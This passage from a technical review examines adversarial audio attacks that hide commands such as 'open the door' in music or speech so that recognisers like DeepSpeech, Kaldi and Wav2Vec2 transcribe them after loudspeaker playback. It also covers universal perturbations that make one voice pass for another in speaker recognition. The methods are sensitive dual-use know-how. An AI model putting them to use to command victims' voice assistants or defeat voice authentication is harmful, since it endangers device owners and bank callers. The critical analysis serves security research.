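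To make the clips less noticeable, the researchers ran a further search that also penalised any part of the perturbation that the carrier would not mask. This search took another 10,000 steps. The earlier steps were mainly meant to reduce audibility, and the later ones to recover robustness. The table gives the results in the 100 test rooms, with unaltered speech for comparison. For altered clips, the word error rate is measured against the attacker's sentence.

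| Clips | Exact sentence | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 31.4% | 15.4% |
| Robust, cap loosened by 300 units | 63.0% | 14.5% |
| Robust, cap loosened by 400 units | 64.6% | 13.8% |
| Robust and masked | 49.7% | 23.0% |

Lingvo therefore got the attacker's sentence exactly right about twice as often as it did ordinary speech in the same rooms. The search had fitted the sound to this one recogniser, which no speaker does, and this helps explain the difference. The two groups have similar word error rates overall, so the transcripts of failed attacks must have contained more errors. Roughly 39% of their words were wrong, compared with 22% in the imperfect transcripts of ordinary speech.

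Raising the cap further, from 300 to 400 units, increased the success rate by less than two percentage points. Qin and colleagues write that a louder perturbation can always improve robustness, but they kept the cap fairly low because they wanted clips that might go unnoticed.

Without masking, the perturbations in the robust clips were easy to hear. Listeners who compared a robust clip with the original recording picked out the original 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Masking reduced this to 89%. For masked clips that did not have to work in rooms, the figure was 66%. Qin and colleagues point to a similar gap for images, where attacks that survive being printed and photographed need more than 16 times as much distortion as attacks that don't have to.

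The 49.7% success rate of the masked clips also seems to leave out some failures. For 19% of the robust clips, the extra search never found a version that worked in eight out of ten rooms, and the researchers describe the 49.7% as applying to the other 81%. If so, the success rate for all clips is nearer 40%.

Qin and colleagues call their simulated environment "highly-realistic", but it reproduced only reverberation. The clips did not fully work when played through loudspeakers, and they give no success rate for those tests. The study shows that one perturbation can produce a chosen sentence in many rooms the attacker has not tried, provided that those rooms come from the same simulator used to optimise it.

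### Where the room responses come from

Measured impulse responses capture details that simple simulators leave out, but their variety is limited. Yakura and Sakuma combined 615 responses from several public collections, most of which other researchers had built for work on removing reverberation. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which uses the same method to protect speakers from unwanted transcription, also uses 615, but from collections made in Aachen and at MIT. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, use 271 from the MIT collection to prepare a roughly one-second sound that an attacker plays just before someone speaks. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies a response from the Aachen collection at randomly chosen steps and uses music without reverberation at the others.

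A simulator can produce as many rooms as the attacker wants, but only of the kind it models. Qin, Schönherr and their colleagues use box-shaped rooms, as does *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), which attacks systems that identify people by their voices. Protopopov makes the box slightly more realistic by placing a smaller box inside it to represent a sofa and giving one wall the properties of a curtain.

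Ettenhofer and colleagues use a neural network that predicts an impulse response from a room's dimensions, its absorption and the positions of the devices. The network is fast enough to supply new responses at every optimisation step. To test whether new responses make a difference, they compared them with fixed pools of responses from the same network, with "Please open the door" as the target phrase.

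| Responses used in the search | Exact target in simulated rooms |
|---|---|
| 32, all from one room | 14% |
| 32, from different rooms | 18% |
| 128, all from one room | 48% |
| 128, from different rooms | 46% |
| New ones at every step | 86% |

With a small pool, the search finds a perturbation that works with those particular responses but often fails with others. It made little difference whether the pool covered one room or many, which suggests that the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone matter more than the room. However, the test responses came from the same network as those used in the search, which favours the last row. When the researchers played the clips in an office, none of the five versions produced the exact target.

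Some evidence suggests that attacks in simulation do not depend on flaws in the simulated rooms. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) studies attacks on software that removes noise from speech. Its main experiments used a mix of simulated and measured room responses. With measured responses only, the attack still reduced an intelligibility score that runs from 0 to 1 by more than 0.4 when the background noise was no more than 30 decibels quieter than the speech. But the researchers calculated this result without playing the audio through a loudspeaker, and degrading speech is easier than making a recogniser output a chosen sentence.

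The main attacks on speech recognisers combine these choices in different ways:

| Study | Room responses | Used at each step | Other distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma | 615 measured | A random sample | Noise, fixed band limits |
| Qin and colleagues | 1,000 simulated | One, later a set of ten | None |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Simulated, newly drawn | One, kept for ten steps | None |
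| Ettenhofer and colleagues | Network-generated | Eight new ones | Noise, time shifts |
| Protopopov | Over 700 simulated | All | Device filter, time shifts |
| Liu and colleagues | 271 measured | Random draws | Noise, random band limits, time shifts |

### Wide or narrow ranges of rooms

The two direct tests disagree on whether an attacker who knows roughly what the victim's room is like benefits from simulating only similar rooms. With a narrower range of rooms, more changes to the audio should help in all of them, so the perturbation could be quieter or more reliable.

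Schönherr and colleagues compared two ranges of simulated rooms. The wide range had rooms 2 to 15 metres long and reverberation times of up to a second, and the narrow range was meant to match their laboratory. With speech as the carrier, the wide range gave a word error rate of 42% when they played the clips, against 65% for the narrow range. They conclude that knowing the room is unnecessary and that a general attack is more likely to succeed. The evidence is thin. The wide range produced five exact matches from 20 speech clips, against two for the narrow range, but the narrow range produced more with music and birdsong. The narrow range also did not fit the laboratory, because it covered ceiling heights of 3 to 5 metres and the real ceiling was about 2.8 metres.

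Ettenhofer and colleagues varied only the reverberation time and found the opposite. In their office, narrowing the range from 0.4–0.8 seconds to 0.4–0.5 seconds cut the word error rate from 95% to 75%, and only the narrower range gave any exact matches. They had not measured the office's reverberation time, so they inferred it from which range worked best. An attacker could do the same only by testing clips in the victim's room. The two studies used different recognisers and equipment, and neither settles the question. A narrow range probably helps if it includes the room's actual reverberation time but does harm otherwise, so a wide range is safer for an attacker who has never been in the room.

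### Band limits, noise and time shifts

Playback changes audio in other ways besides reverberation, and most attacks include some of these changes in the average. Small loudspeakers, for example, reproduce low frequencies poorly, so an attacker gains little by putting part of the perturbation there. Yakura and Sakuma restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where they had observed the least distortion. Liu and colleagues instead simulated many possible devices by randomly varying the range of frequencies each one reproduces, with a lower limit between 1 and 1,000 Hz and an upper limit between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz. Their search can therefore use unreliable frequencies to the extent that they help on average, whereas Yakura and Sakuma's restriction excludes them.

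Yakura and Sakuma also tested which of their three measures mattered by playing audio made without some of them. With band limits and noise but no room responses, they could still make a recogniser output "hello world", but the perturbation had to be more powerful than the music. Adding room responses reduced the required power by a factor of about 22 for one piece of music and 36 for the other. All the other incomplete combinations failed, including room responses with band limits but without noise. Noise presumably matters because it rules out perturbations that only just work, which the other two measures don't do directly.

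To handle time shifts, the program adds a random amount of silence before the clip, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one alignment with the recogniser's windows. To test how much this step and the others contribute, Protopopov removed each in turn, made one clip with each version of the search, and played each clip ten times from a small portable loudspeaker to a laptop running Wav2Vec2, a widely used open recogniser.

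| Version of the search | Exact matches in 10 plays | Word error rate | Hours to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures | 4 | 9% | 11.5 |
| No device filter | 2 | 20% | 8.2 |
| No time shifts | 1 | 24% | 5.0 |
| No simulated rooms | 0 | 87% | 1.1 |

Leaving out the simulated rooms made by far the largest difference. The other differences amount to two or three plays of a single clip, so they could easily be due to chance. The device filter is unlikely to do much, because it passes everything between 50 and 8,000 Hz, and a recording at 16,000 samples per second contains nothing above 8,000 Hz.

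In all four versions, Protopopov also included a penalty for audible parts of the perturbation, which he had expected to weaken the attack. With the penalty, the full version had four exact matches in ten plays and a word error rate of 9%, compared with no matches and 44% without it. He treats this as an unexpected benefit of masking, but a simpler possible explanation is that the clip with the penalty was optimised for 11.5 hours and the other for only one. It took longer because the program increased the penalty only after the clip had worked in every simulated room, and then had to make it work in all of them again. Running the search without the penalty for 11.5 hours would show whether the penalty or the extra time made the difference.

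### Measuring the target's own path

An attacker who had hacked the victim's device and measured the acoustic path to its microphone would not need to average over simulated rooms. Chen and colleagues call the task trivial in that case, but the measurement would be accurate only until someone moved the device or the furniture.

An attacker with access to the room but not to the device could get some of the same benefit by trial and error. Yakura and Sakuma played each of 500 intermediate versions of a clip ten times, which took more than 18 hours per clip, and reported the versions that worked. This testing selects perturbations that suit the test room, even though the search used impulse responses from elsewhere.

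Chen and colleagues instead measured responses with several devices in several places and tried to remove whatever was specific to each of them. They first optimise the perturbation over the measured responses, as in the standard method. According to their results, this works over a distance of about a metre but not much farther, because responses differ more from place to place at long range. They therefore add a second neural network, called a discriminator, which tries to tell from the recogniser's output which environment and device a response came from. The new objective is

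$$L = L_g-\beta L_d ,$$

where $L_g$ is the usual loss on the attacker's sentence, $L_d$ is the discriminator's loss and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The minus sign means that the search favours perturbations that make the discriminator guess wrongly. If it can no longer tell the environments apart, the effect of the perturbation is similar in all of them. Plain averaging also favours such perturbations, but it allows a clip to do very well in some rooms and badly in others, and this objective discourages that. With this addition, the attack worked in playback at several metres.

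### From simulated rooms to real ones

Success in new simulated rooms is evidence that a perturbation doesn't depend on the particular rooms used in the search. It doesn't show whether the perturbation survives distortions missing from both the search and the test, and adding more rooms doesn't help with these. The remaining gap between simulated and real rooms can be large. Protopopov's search ran until Wav2Vec2 output the exact target in more than 700 simulated rooms, yet the best clip produced it in only four of ten plays in a real room. Ettenhofer and colleagues saw a larger drop, from 86% in simulation to no exact matches in the office. They suspect that their simulation left out something important, possibly the responses of the loudspeaker and microphone.

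Failure in simulation is more informative than success, because a perturbation that fails after a plain convolution is unlikely to work in a real room, which adds noise and device effects to the same reverberation. Simulation is therefore a quick way to rule out attacks, such as those of Carlini and Wagner, before anyone spends hours on playback.

The simulated distortions can be non-linear. An attacker can include an overdriven loudspeaker or a noise suppressor in the average, as long as the program can compute or approximate how changes to the perturbation affect the loss after that distortion. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), which covers attacks on systems that verify a speaker's identity, finds that most studies do not fully model non-linear distortion, and that attacks designed with room responses often become less effective under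 realistic conditions. Commercial products are also difficult to model because outsiders don't know exactly what processing the device applies.

Ordinary sounds can weaken an attack if they were left out of the optimisation. Liu and colleagues included steady white noise in their search, and this noise then had almost no effect on the attack. Short bursts such as clicks and claps, which they had not included, noticeably lowered its success rate, though they do not say by how much.

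## Laboratory playback against speech recognisers

In a laboratory playback test, researchers play adversarial clips through a loudspeaker, record them with a microphone or phone, and give the recordings to a recogniser running on a computer. The sound passes through real equipment and a real room, but it skips most of the processing that a commercial assistant applies, because any phone used only makes the recording. Most of the attacks below also assume that the attacker knows the recogniser's parameters. Even so, published success rates range from zero to 100%. The rates vary partly because the attacks differ, and partly because researchers differed in what they counted as a trial and which clips they reported.

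### The first clips to survive playback

Yuan and colleagues hid commands in songs and reported in *CommanderSong* (2018) that the Kaldi speech recogniser could pick them up over the air. To prepare the songs, they modelled the noise that playback adds. *Metamorph* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, 2020) lists CommanderSong's success rate as 78% at 1.5 metres. According to Yakura and Sakuma, the signal-to-noise ratio was below 2 decibels in every case, so the perturbation had more than 63% of the song's power.

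Schönherr and colleagues call this playback test very limited and object that the attack depended heavily on particular loudspeakers and recording devices, because its parameters needed adjusting to them. A noise model also leaves out reflections. When Yakura and Sakuma made clips without room responses, the perturbation had to be more than twice as powerful as the music. Yakura and Sakuma attacked a different recogniser, so the two results are not directly comparable, but both suggest that an attacker who ignores reflections needs a more powerful perturbation.

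Yakura and Sakuma's playback test used a small JBL portable loudspeaker and a Sony microphone half a metre apart in a meeting room. The carriers were four seconds of a Bach cello suite and four seconds of a pop song that Yuan and colleagues had used. The target phrases were "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google". In a second test, they broadcast the clips by FM to a portable radio in the same room and recorded the radio's loudspeaker. For all six combinations of music and phrase, they report a clip that worked in ten out of ten plays by each route.

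The pop song needed a weaker perturbation than the cello suite for every phrase. For "open the door" the difference was 8 decibels, or more than a factor of six in power. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' earlier suggestion that speech sounds in the singing combine with the perturbation to form the command, although only two pieces of music were compared.

### Choosing the clips that worked

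The 100% figures describe clips that Yakura and Sakuma chose because they had worked. They played 500 intermediate versions of each clip ten times, for a total of 30,000 plays across the six combinations. For each combination, they reported the version with the quietest perturbation among those that had never failed, either through the loudspeaker or over the radio. The experiment therefore shows that, for each combination, at least one of the 500 versions worked every time in that room. The paper gives no average success rate for the 500.

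Luck can help a version qualify. Suppose a version really works in 80% of plays. The chance that it succeeds 20 times in a row is

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012 ,$$

so about one in every 100 such versions would pass with a perfect record. At a true rate of 90%, 12 in 100 would pass. Picking the quietest version that passed makes this worse, because quieter perturbations generally fail more often, and the quietest one to pass is therefore the most likely to have been lucky. The clips probably do work most of the time, but their true rate is likely to be somewhat below 100%.

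Yakura and Sakuma do not report playing the six chosen clips again, which would have removed this bias. They also do not report playing them in a second room, which would have shown whether the selection had favoured clips that suited the first one.

Selection also affects comparisons between attacks. Yakura and Sakuma point out that their clips based on the pop song needed less perturbation than *CommanderSong* did, with signal-to-noise ratios of 2.6 to 13.4 decibels compared with less than 2. Some of this improvement probably comes from their method, but some may come from choosing from 500 versions.

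An attacker can also calculate a batch of clips and keep the most robust, as Schönherr and colleagues recommend. The best clip is therefore more relevant to security than the average one, provided that the attacker can identify it in advance. An attacker who has never been in the victim's room has to test the clips elsewhere, which helps only if the same clips do well in both places.

### Distance in rooms the attacker has not measured

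Chen and colleagues and Schönherr and colleagues both tested clips in rooms that had not been used in the search. Chen and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech using 370 room responses from four public collections. They played the clips through a high-quality loudspeaker in an office about 11 metres long and 7 metres wide, and recorded them with four models of phone. They played each clip 100 times at each of 29 positions, nine with a clear line of sight between loudspeaker and phone and 20 without. They counted a play as successful only if DeepSpeech output the complete target sentence.

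Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the attack. The basic version averages the loss over the 370 responses. The robust version adds the discriminator, which penalises features specific to one environment, and a stability term, which penalises perturbations for which a little added noise changes the recogniser's output. They added the stability term because they had noticed that DeepSpeech might give a character in the target a probability of 0.9 before playback and only 0.1 afterwards. The third version gives up some robustness for sound quality. It leaves parts of the carrier unaltered and shapes the perturbation elsewhere to resemble a background sound such as birdsong.

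| Distance, clear line of sight | Basic | Robust | Better sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 m | about 60% | 100% | over 90% |
| 3 m | 0% | 100% | over 90% |
| 5 m | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 m | 0% | 50% | 5% |

The difference between the first two columns is the best evidence that plain averaging over room responses is not enough at a distance. It does not show how much the discriminator contributes, because the robust version also includes the stability term. The public collections only covered distances up to 3 metres, which may help explain why even the robust version became unreliable at 8 metres.

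A hundred plays at one position measure how repeatable the result is there, but give little evidence about a position half a metre to the side. A test with a moving phone provides some of that evidence. One of the researchers carried the phone towards and away from the loudspeaker at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the robust clips still worked almost every time. The room response changed continuously as the phone moved, so the clips cannot have depended on one exact pattern of reflections.

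Equipment and loudness had more effect. At 5 metres, the robust clips worked almost every time on an iPhone 8 and a Samsung Galaxy S7, but only about 65% of the time on a Nexus 5X, the cheapest of the four phones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the Nexus's hardware was the cause. They played the clips at 75 decibels, about as loud as a television at high volume, in a room with 35 decibels of background noise. At 55 decibels, the robust clips' success rate fell to 90%, and at 45 decibels it was low. Background music at 50 decibels hardly affected the robust clips played at full volume, but it reduced the success rate of the better-sounding clips to about 60%.

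The hidden sentences were also short relative to the carriers. Chen and colleagues allowed at most one target character for every five of the recogniser's frames, or ten characters per second. Packing the characters more densely reduced both the attack's success and the sound quality.

### Mixed results with simulated rooms

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, using only simulated responses. For each condition, they generated 20 clips and played each one five times. They measured the word error rate and counted the clips that produced the attacker's sentence exactly. They ran their main tests in the laboratory with adjustable acoustics, with the loudspeaker and microphone about 3 metres apart. The table gives the number of exact successes out of 20 speech clips.

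| Part of the simulated response used | RT60 0.42 s | RT60 0.51 s | RT60 0.65 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 samples | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| First 1,024 samples | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| First 8,192 samples | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Longer responses had clearly improved the word error rate, but the number of complete successes stayed at six or seven out of 60 in every row. This may be because the louder perturbations pushed more clips past the file's maximum value, which ruled them out for playback. With numbers this small, chance could also explain the pattern.

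The counting rule is generous because a clip appears to count as successful if any of its five plays gave the exact sentence. A clip with a 20% chance of working on each play has a 67% chance of passing this test ($1-0.8^5$). Schönherr and colleagues justify the rule by saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once, but playing a noisy clip five times is also more likely to attract attention.

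Their claim that a general attack does better than one adapted to the room is also less convincing when only complete sentences are counted. Across speech, music and birdsong, each version produced six complete successes from 60 clips, so the general version's lower word error rates mean only that its failed clips came closer to the target sentences. The results support the weaker conclusion that an attacker loses little by not knowing the room. The researchers even describe checking the adapted clips against a response measured in the laboratory.

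Schönherr and colleagues also varied the distance from 1 to 6 metres at the shortest reverberation time. The word error rate rose at first, but without masking it fell again at the longer distances. The critical distance may explain why it stopped rising. It was about 1.1 metres in this laboratory, so at 2 metres the reflections already carried more than three times the energy of the direct sound. Beyond that point, moving the loudspeaker farther away changes the mixture of direct and reflected sound less and less. The attack was also prepared for long distances, since some of the simulated rooms were 15 metres long.

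In a further test, the clips were played in three ordinary rooms. The distances given here are calculated from the reported coordinates of the loudspeaker and microphone.

| Room | Distance | RT60 | Word error rate | Exact successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 2.9 m | 0.80 s | 40.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 1.9 m | 0.74 s | 55.3% | 1 of 20 |
| Office, 31 m² | 3.7 m | 0.64 s | 74.0% | 1 of 20 |

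The researchers were surprised that the most reverberant room gave the best result. But reverberation time alone is a poor guide, because the strength of the reflections also depends on distance and room size. If all three ceilings were 3 metres high, the reflections would have had about 9 times the energy of the direct sound in the lecture room, 7 times in the meeting room and 29 times in the office. This would explain why the office was the hardest, but not why the lecture room was easier than the meeting room.

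At about 3 metres, Chen and colleagues report success in every play, whereas Schönherr and colleagues found at best 5 successful clips in 20. The studies differ in the recogniser, the search method and probably the density of the hidden text. The measured responses that Chen and colleagues used also include the effects of real loudspeakers and microphones, which the simulated ones leave out. Nobody has run both attacks on the same recogniser in the same room, so we cannot tell which difference matters most.

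### Attacks without a line of sight

An attacker may want to hide the loudspeaker or play the clip from another room. Furniture or walls then block the direct sound, so the microphone receives mainly reflections.

Chen and colleagues also tested 20 positions without a line of sight, in the office and the corridor outside, with the loudspeaker facing a wall or a wooden partition. In *Metamorph*, they report an average success rate of 85.5% in "most" of these settings. Their poster on the same work gives this as the average over 11 of the 20 positions. The attack presumably did worse at the other nine, so the average over all 20 would be lower. At the worst position, in a corner of the office, the recogniser got only 46% of the characters right. The attack worked consistently well in the corridor. The clips with better sound quality never produced the target sentence at 11 of the 20 positions,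 and their best success rate at any position was 25%.

Schönherr and colleagues put the loudspeaker under a table in the lecture room and the meeting room, and outside the open door of the office. The word error rate rose from 40% to 71% in the lecture room, from 55% to 62% in the meeting room and from 74% to 83% in the office. In the lecture room, the hidden loudspeaker was a metre closer to the microphone than the visible one had been, so the obstruction caused the increase there. Only one clip in 60 produced the exact sentence, and it was played from outside the office.

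Both studies therefore show that an attack can work without a line of sight. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it can also be reliable in some positions, but an attacker cannot identify those positions without testing the path.

### A near-total failure at half a metre

Ettenhofer and colleagues obtained much worse results in a small, fairly quiet office. They attacked a recogniser from SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit, using 50 recordings of read speech and four target sentences. They played each clip ten times through a consumer loudspeaker to a Blue Yeti microphone. At half a metre, no play produced the exact target. The word error rate was about 95% at that distance, 98% at 2 metres and 99% at 3 metres.

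Even the 95% needs a baseline, because the original recording may share a word or two with the target by chance. For this reason, clips that the researchers had not prepared for playback scored about 99%, although their transcripts were no closer to the target than the original recording's. The prepared clips did slightly better, and their transcripts often contained individual words from the target.

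Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that the failure came from leaving device responses out of their simulation. Equipment can matter, since Chen and colleagues' attack was less reliable on the Nexus phone than on the others. But Schönherr and colleagues also left out device responses, and some of their clips worked at six times the distance. The omission therefore probably explains only part of the failure.

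A second explanation is that the simulated rooms were too varied. With the narrower range of reverberation times, the target sentence "Please open the door" was transcribed exactly in 8.4% of plays. If the researchers played all 50 clips ten times, that is 42 successes, 20 of which came from two clips that succeeded every time. Reporting only these two clips, as Yakura and Sakuma reported only their best, would give a success rate of 100%. The 8.4% also benefits from selection, since the researchers chose this range after testing several in the same office.

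The clips may also have had too little margin. The program increases the penalty on the perturbation whenever the clip keeps working, so it produces clips that only just work in the simulated rooms. Any distortion that the simulation leaves out could then break them. One result counts against this explanation. Clips that used masking did no better in the office, even though their perturbations were much more powerful, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.6 decibels instead of 15.6. However, masking concentrates this power where the carrier is loud, and the power may be less effective there. Playing clips made with a fixed, low penalty would test the explanation more directly.

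The attack failed even though it had done well in simulation and the playback conditions were easy. This suggests that when a method succeeds in one laboratory, a similar one may still fail in another, even when the audio is played from half a metre away.

### Ten plays of a single clip

Protopopov tested his clips on Wav2Vec2 by playing them through a JBL Go 3 portable loudspeaker and recording them with a ThinkPad laptop's built-in microphone. He does not report the distance or the type of room. His best clip worked in four out of ten plays, and the one made without simulated rooms never worked.

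These figures are very uncertain. If the plays are independent, four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%. Even a difference of four successes to none would arise about 9% of the time if the two clips were equally good. The word error rates show the difference more clearly, but they too come from single clips. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' results, two clips never failed and most never worked, so a result from a single clip can be very misleading.

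Protopopov also made four clips without the penalty for audible changes, one with each version of the method. None produced an exact match in ten plays. The table compares word error rates, with the hours each search took in brackets.

| Version of the search | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 44% (1.0) | 9% (11.5) |
| No device filter | 45% (1.4) | 20% (8.2) |
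| No time shifts | 83% (0.5) | 24% (5.0) |
| No simulated rooms | 86% (0.3) | 87% (1.1) |

The penalty appears to help in the first three rows, where it extended the search by several hours, but it made no difference in the last row, where the search was still short. This fits the suspicion that the clips improved because of the extra search time rather than the masking itself. But the last row also lacked simulated rooms, so more time might not have helped there, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of search time from that of masking.

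### Causing any error instead of a chosen sentence

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an untargeted attack, unlike the earlier ones, which all try to produce a particular sentence. It also generates a complete new version of the speech instead of adding a layer of noise to the recording. One neural network converts the recording into features, lists of numbers that describe its speech sounds. The attacker alters these features slightly, and a second network, called a vocoder, turns them back into audio. The attacker uses the parameters of Whisper-small to search for suitable alterations, but the clips are meant to work on other recognisers too.

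The playback test used 100 English utterances from three speakers. The researchers played the altered clips through a loudspeaker at a fixed volume in one indoor setting and recorded them with smartphones facing it. The recogniser got 78.23% of the words wrong, compared with 7.45% for the unaltered recordings played through the same equipment.

The second figure is the control that an untargeted test needs, and it shows that playback alone accounts for only about 7 of the 78 percentage points. Such a control matters less for targeted attacks, because room acoustics alone would not make a recogniser transcribe a cello suite as "open the door".

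The control does not rule out the possibility that the two networks themselves make speech harder to recognise after playback, because Liao and colleagues did not play speech that had passed through them without an attack. With direct input, removing the attack from the search left a word error rate of only 6.6%, so the networks alone probably did not cause the errors after playback.

The attack lost little or no effectiveness in playback, even though the search did not include simulated rooms. When fed directly to Whisper-small, it had caused a word error rate of 75% on a different set of recordings. Changing the speech sounds themselves may produce larger and more consistent differences than adding a faint perturbation, and such differences would survive a room better. The researchers didn't play any conventional attack in the same setting, so the test doesn't show how much of the robustness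 comes from the method and how much from the easier goal.

An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong transcript will do, while a targeted attack must get every word of a chosen sentence right. If a recogniser outputs each word of a six-word command correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole command right only 53% of the time. Distortion from the room hinders a targeted attack but can help an untargeted one. Many of the clips that Schönherr and colleagues counted as failures had replaced much of the original speech with the attacker's words, so they would have succeeded as untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack could disrupt dictation or automatic captions, but it gives the attacker no control over what a voice assistant does.

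Liao and colleagues call their playback test preliminary and say that it covers few speakers, devices and acoustic conditions.

### Which results can be compared

The safest comparisons are between rows from the same study, where the recogniser and equipment stayed the same. These show that distance, obstacles and the range of simulated rooms all affect the result. The rates for Schönherr and colleagues are based on clips, while most of the others are based on individual plays, so the two kinds of rate cannot be compared directly.

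| Study and recogniser | Playback conditions | What the result counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CommanderSong*, Kaldi | 1.5 m | Success rate as Chen and colleagues list it | 78% |
| Yakura and Sakuma, DeepSpeech | Meeting room, 0.5 m | Plays of six clips chosen for their success | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, DeepSpeech | Office, 5 m, robust version | Plays, 100 per clip | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, DeepSpeech | Office, 8 m, robust version | Plays, 100 per clip | 50% |
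| Chen and colleagues, DeepSpeech | No line of sight, robust version | Plays at 11 of 20 positions | 85.5% |
| Schönherr and colleagues, Kaldi | Laboratory, 3 m, RT60 0.42 s, 512 samples | Clips exact in any of five plays | 5 of 20 |
| Schönherr and colleagues, Kaldi | Three other rooms, line of sight | Clips exact in any of five plays | 4 of 60 |
| Schönherr and colleagues, Kaldi | Same three rooms, no line of sight | Clips exact in any of five plays | 1 of 60 |
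| Ettenhofer and colleagues, SpeechBrain | Office, 0.5 m, wide range of rooms | Plays, ten per clip | 0% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, SpeechBrain | Office, 0.5 m, narrow range of rooms | Plays, ten per clip, one target | 8.4% |
| Protopopov, Wav2Vec2 | Portable loudspeaker to laptop | Ten plays of one clip | 40% |
| Liao and colleagues, attack computed on Whisper-small | One indoor setting | Words wrong in 100 utterances | 78.23% (unaltered: 7.45%) |

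Yakura and Sakuma attacked the same recogniser as Chen and colleagues, but their result is for chosen clips at half a metre, while Chen and colleagues' result covers many more plays at ten times the distance. Chen and colleagues' evidence is therefore stronger, although both rows show 100%. Ettenhofer and colleagues note that their word error rate with the narrow range, 75%, is almost the same as the 74% that Schönherr and colleagues measured in an office. They warn against reading much into this because the recognisers, equipment and rooms all differed. The distances also differed, at 0.5 and 3.7 metres. The last row is the only one that measures damage to a transcript instead of control over it.

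## Laboratory playback against speaker recognition and live speech

Speaker recognition systems identify people by their voices. A bank can use one to check a caller, and a smart speaker can use one to respond only to its owner. An attacker wants one person's voice to pass for another's. The system outputs a name or a yes-or-no decision, so the attacker does not have to control a sequence of words. That should make the attack easier to carry out through a loudspeaker, but the one large recorded drop in success rate suggests that playback remains a serious obstacle.

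### How a voice becomes an identity

*Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* attacks a widely studied design called X-vector. The system cuts a recording into 25-millisecond windows, and a neural network computes a list of features $z_t$ for each window $t$ from the sound around it. X-vector then takes the mean and standard deviation of every feature over all $T$ windows. The mean, for example, is

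$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t .$$

Further layers compress these statistics into an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises the voice. A statistical model scores the embedding against each enrolled speaker (a person whose voice is on file). In identification, the system picks the speaker with the highest score. In verification, it accepts or rejects a single claimed identity.

When a speaker recognition system averages features over an utterance, much of the error from reflections cancels if they push the features up in some windows and down in others. A speech recogniser might get a word wrong at each of those points. The effect of a loudspeaker that weakens high frequencies does not cancel, because it is similar in every window. An attack on speaker recognition should therefore tolerate the fine detail of reflections fairly well but remain sensitive to overall changes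 in frequency balance caused by the room and equipment.

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), Li, Shi and colleagues reported an attack that succeeded 98% of the time with direct input but only 50% over the air, even though they had included estimated room responses in the search. *Push the Limit of Adversarial Example Attack on Speaker Recognition in Physical Domain* argues that methods based on room responses neglect the distortion from loudspeakers and microphones, which may explain the drop. This criticism applies most clearly to simulated responses.

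### One perturbation for many sentences

An attacker who wants to disguise live speech cannot compute a new perturbation for each sentence, because the search takes too long. The attacker can instead compute a universal perturbation once, over a large collection of recordings, and then add that same sound to anything the person says.

*Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* uses a one-second perturbation that repeats until the utterance ends. The program that creates it goes through the training recordings one by one, skipping any that the system already identifies as the target speaker. For the rest, it adjusts the perturbation to raise the target's score relative to the highest score among the other speakers. The researchers made one perturbation for each of the 109 speakers in a public collection and tried to make the other 108 pass for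 that speaker.

To prepare for playback, they simulated a room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres with 120 random placements of the loudspeaker and microphone, using 100 in the search and 20 for testing. The table gives average success rates. The levels, like Carlini and Wagner's 31 decibels, compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the voice.

| Peak of the perturbation relative to the voice | Direct input | Simulated room |
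|---|---|---|
| −18.8 dB | 99.95% | 90.2% |
| −23.3 dB | 98.4% | 86.2% |
| −34.0 dB | 83.8% | 78.3% |

The search for the perturbations in the right-hand column included room responses. When the search left out room responses, the loudest setting succeeded only 1.3% of the time in the simulated room, only slightly above the 0.9% expected from random guessing among 109 speakers. Averaging features over an utterance therefore did not by itself protect the attack from reverberation.

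None of these figures comes from playback. The tests used new placements but the same room as the search, and the researchers assume that the attacker knows both the room's layout and the model's parameters. The 90% therefore applies to an attacker with the right room and ideal equipment. The 50% that Li, Shi and colleagues measured over the air is a better guide to how much playback can weaken an attack, though the two attacks also differ in other ways.

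"Universal" also has a limited meaning here. The test sentences came from the same 109 people as the training recordings, so the results do not show that a perturbation would work on the voice of someone outside that group. The success rate also depended on whom the attacker wanted to impersonate. With direct input at the quietest setting, it ranged from 53% for the hardest target to 95% for the easiest.

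The universal attack took 0.015 seconds on average to launch, while computing a perturbation for one recording took at least 15 seconds. The researchers call this a hundredfold speed-up, but their figures imply a factor of a thousand.

### When the perturbation plays while somebody talks

In most playback tests, the researchers mix the carrier and the perturbation in one file and play the mixture. An attacker who wants to alter what a live speaker appears to say, or who the speaker appears to be, can play only the perturbation. The voice comes from the person's mouth and the perturbation from a loudspeaker somewhere else. If $h_a$ describes the path from the mouth to the microphone and $h_b$ the path from the loudspeaker, including the loudspeaker itself, the microphone receives

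$$y(n) = (h_a * x)(n) + (h_b * \delta)(n-d) + v(n),$$

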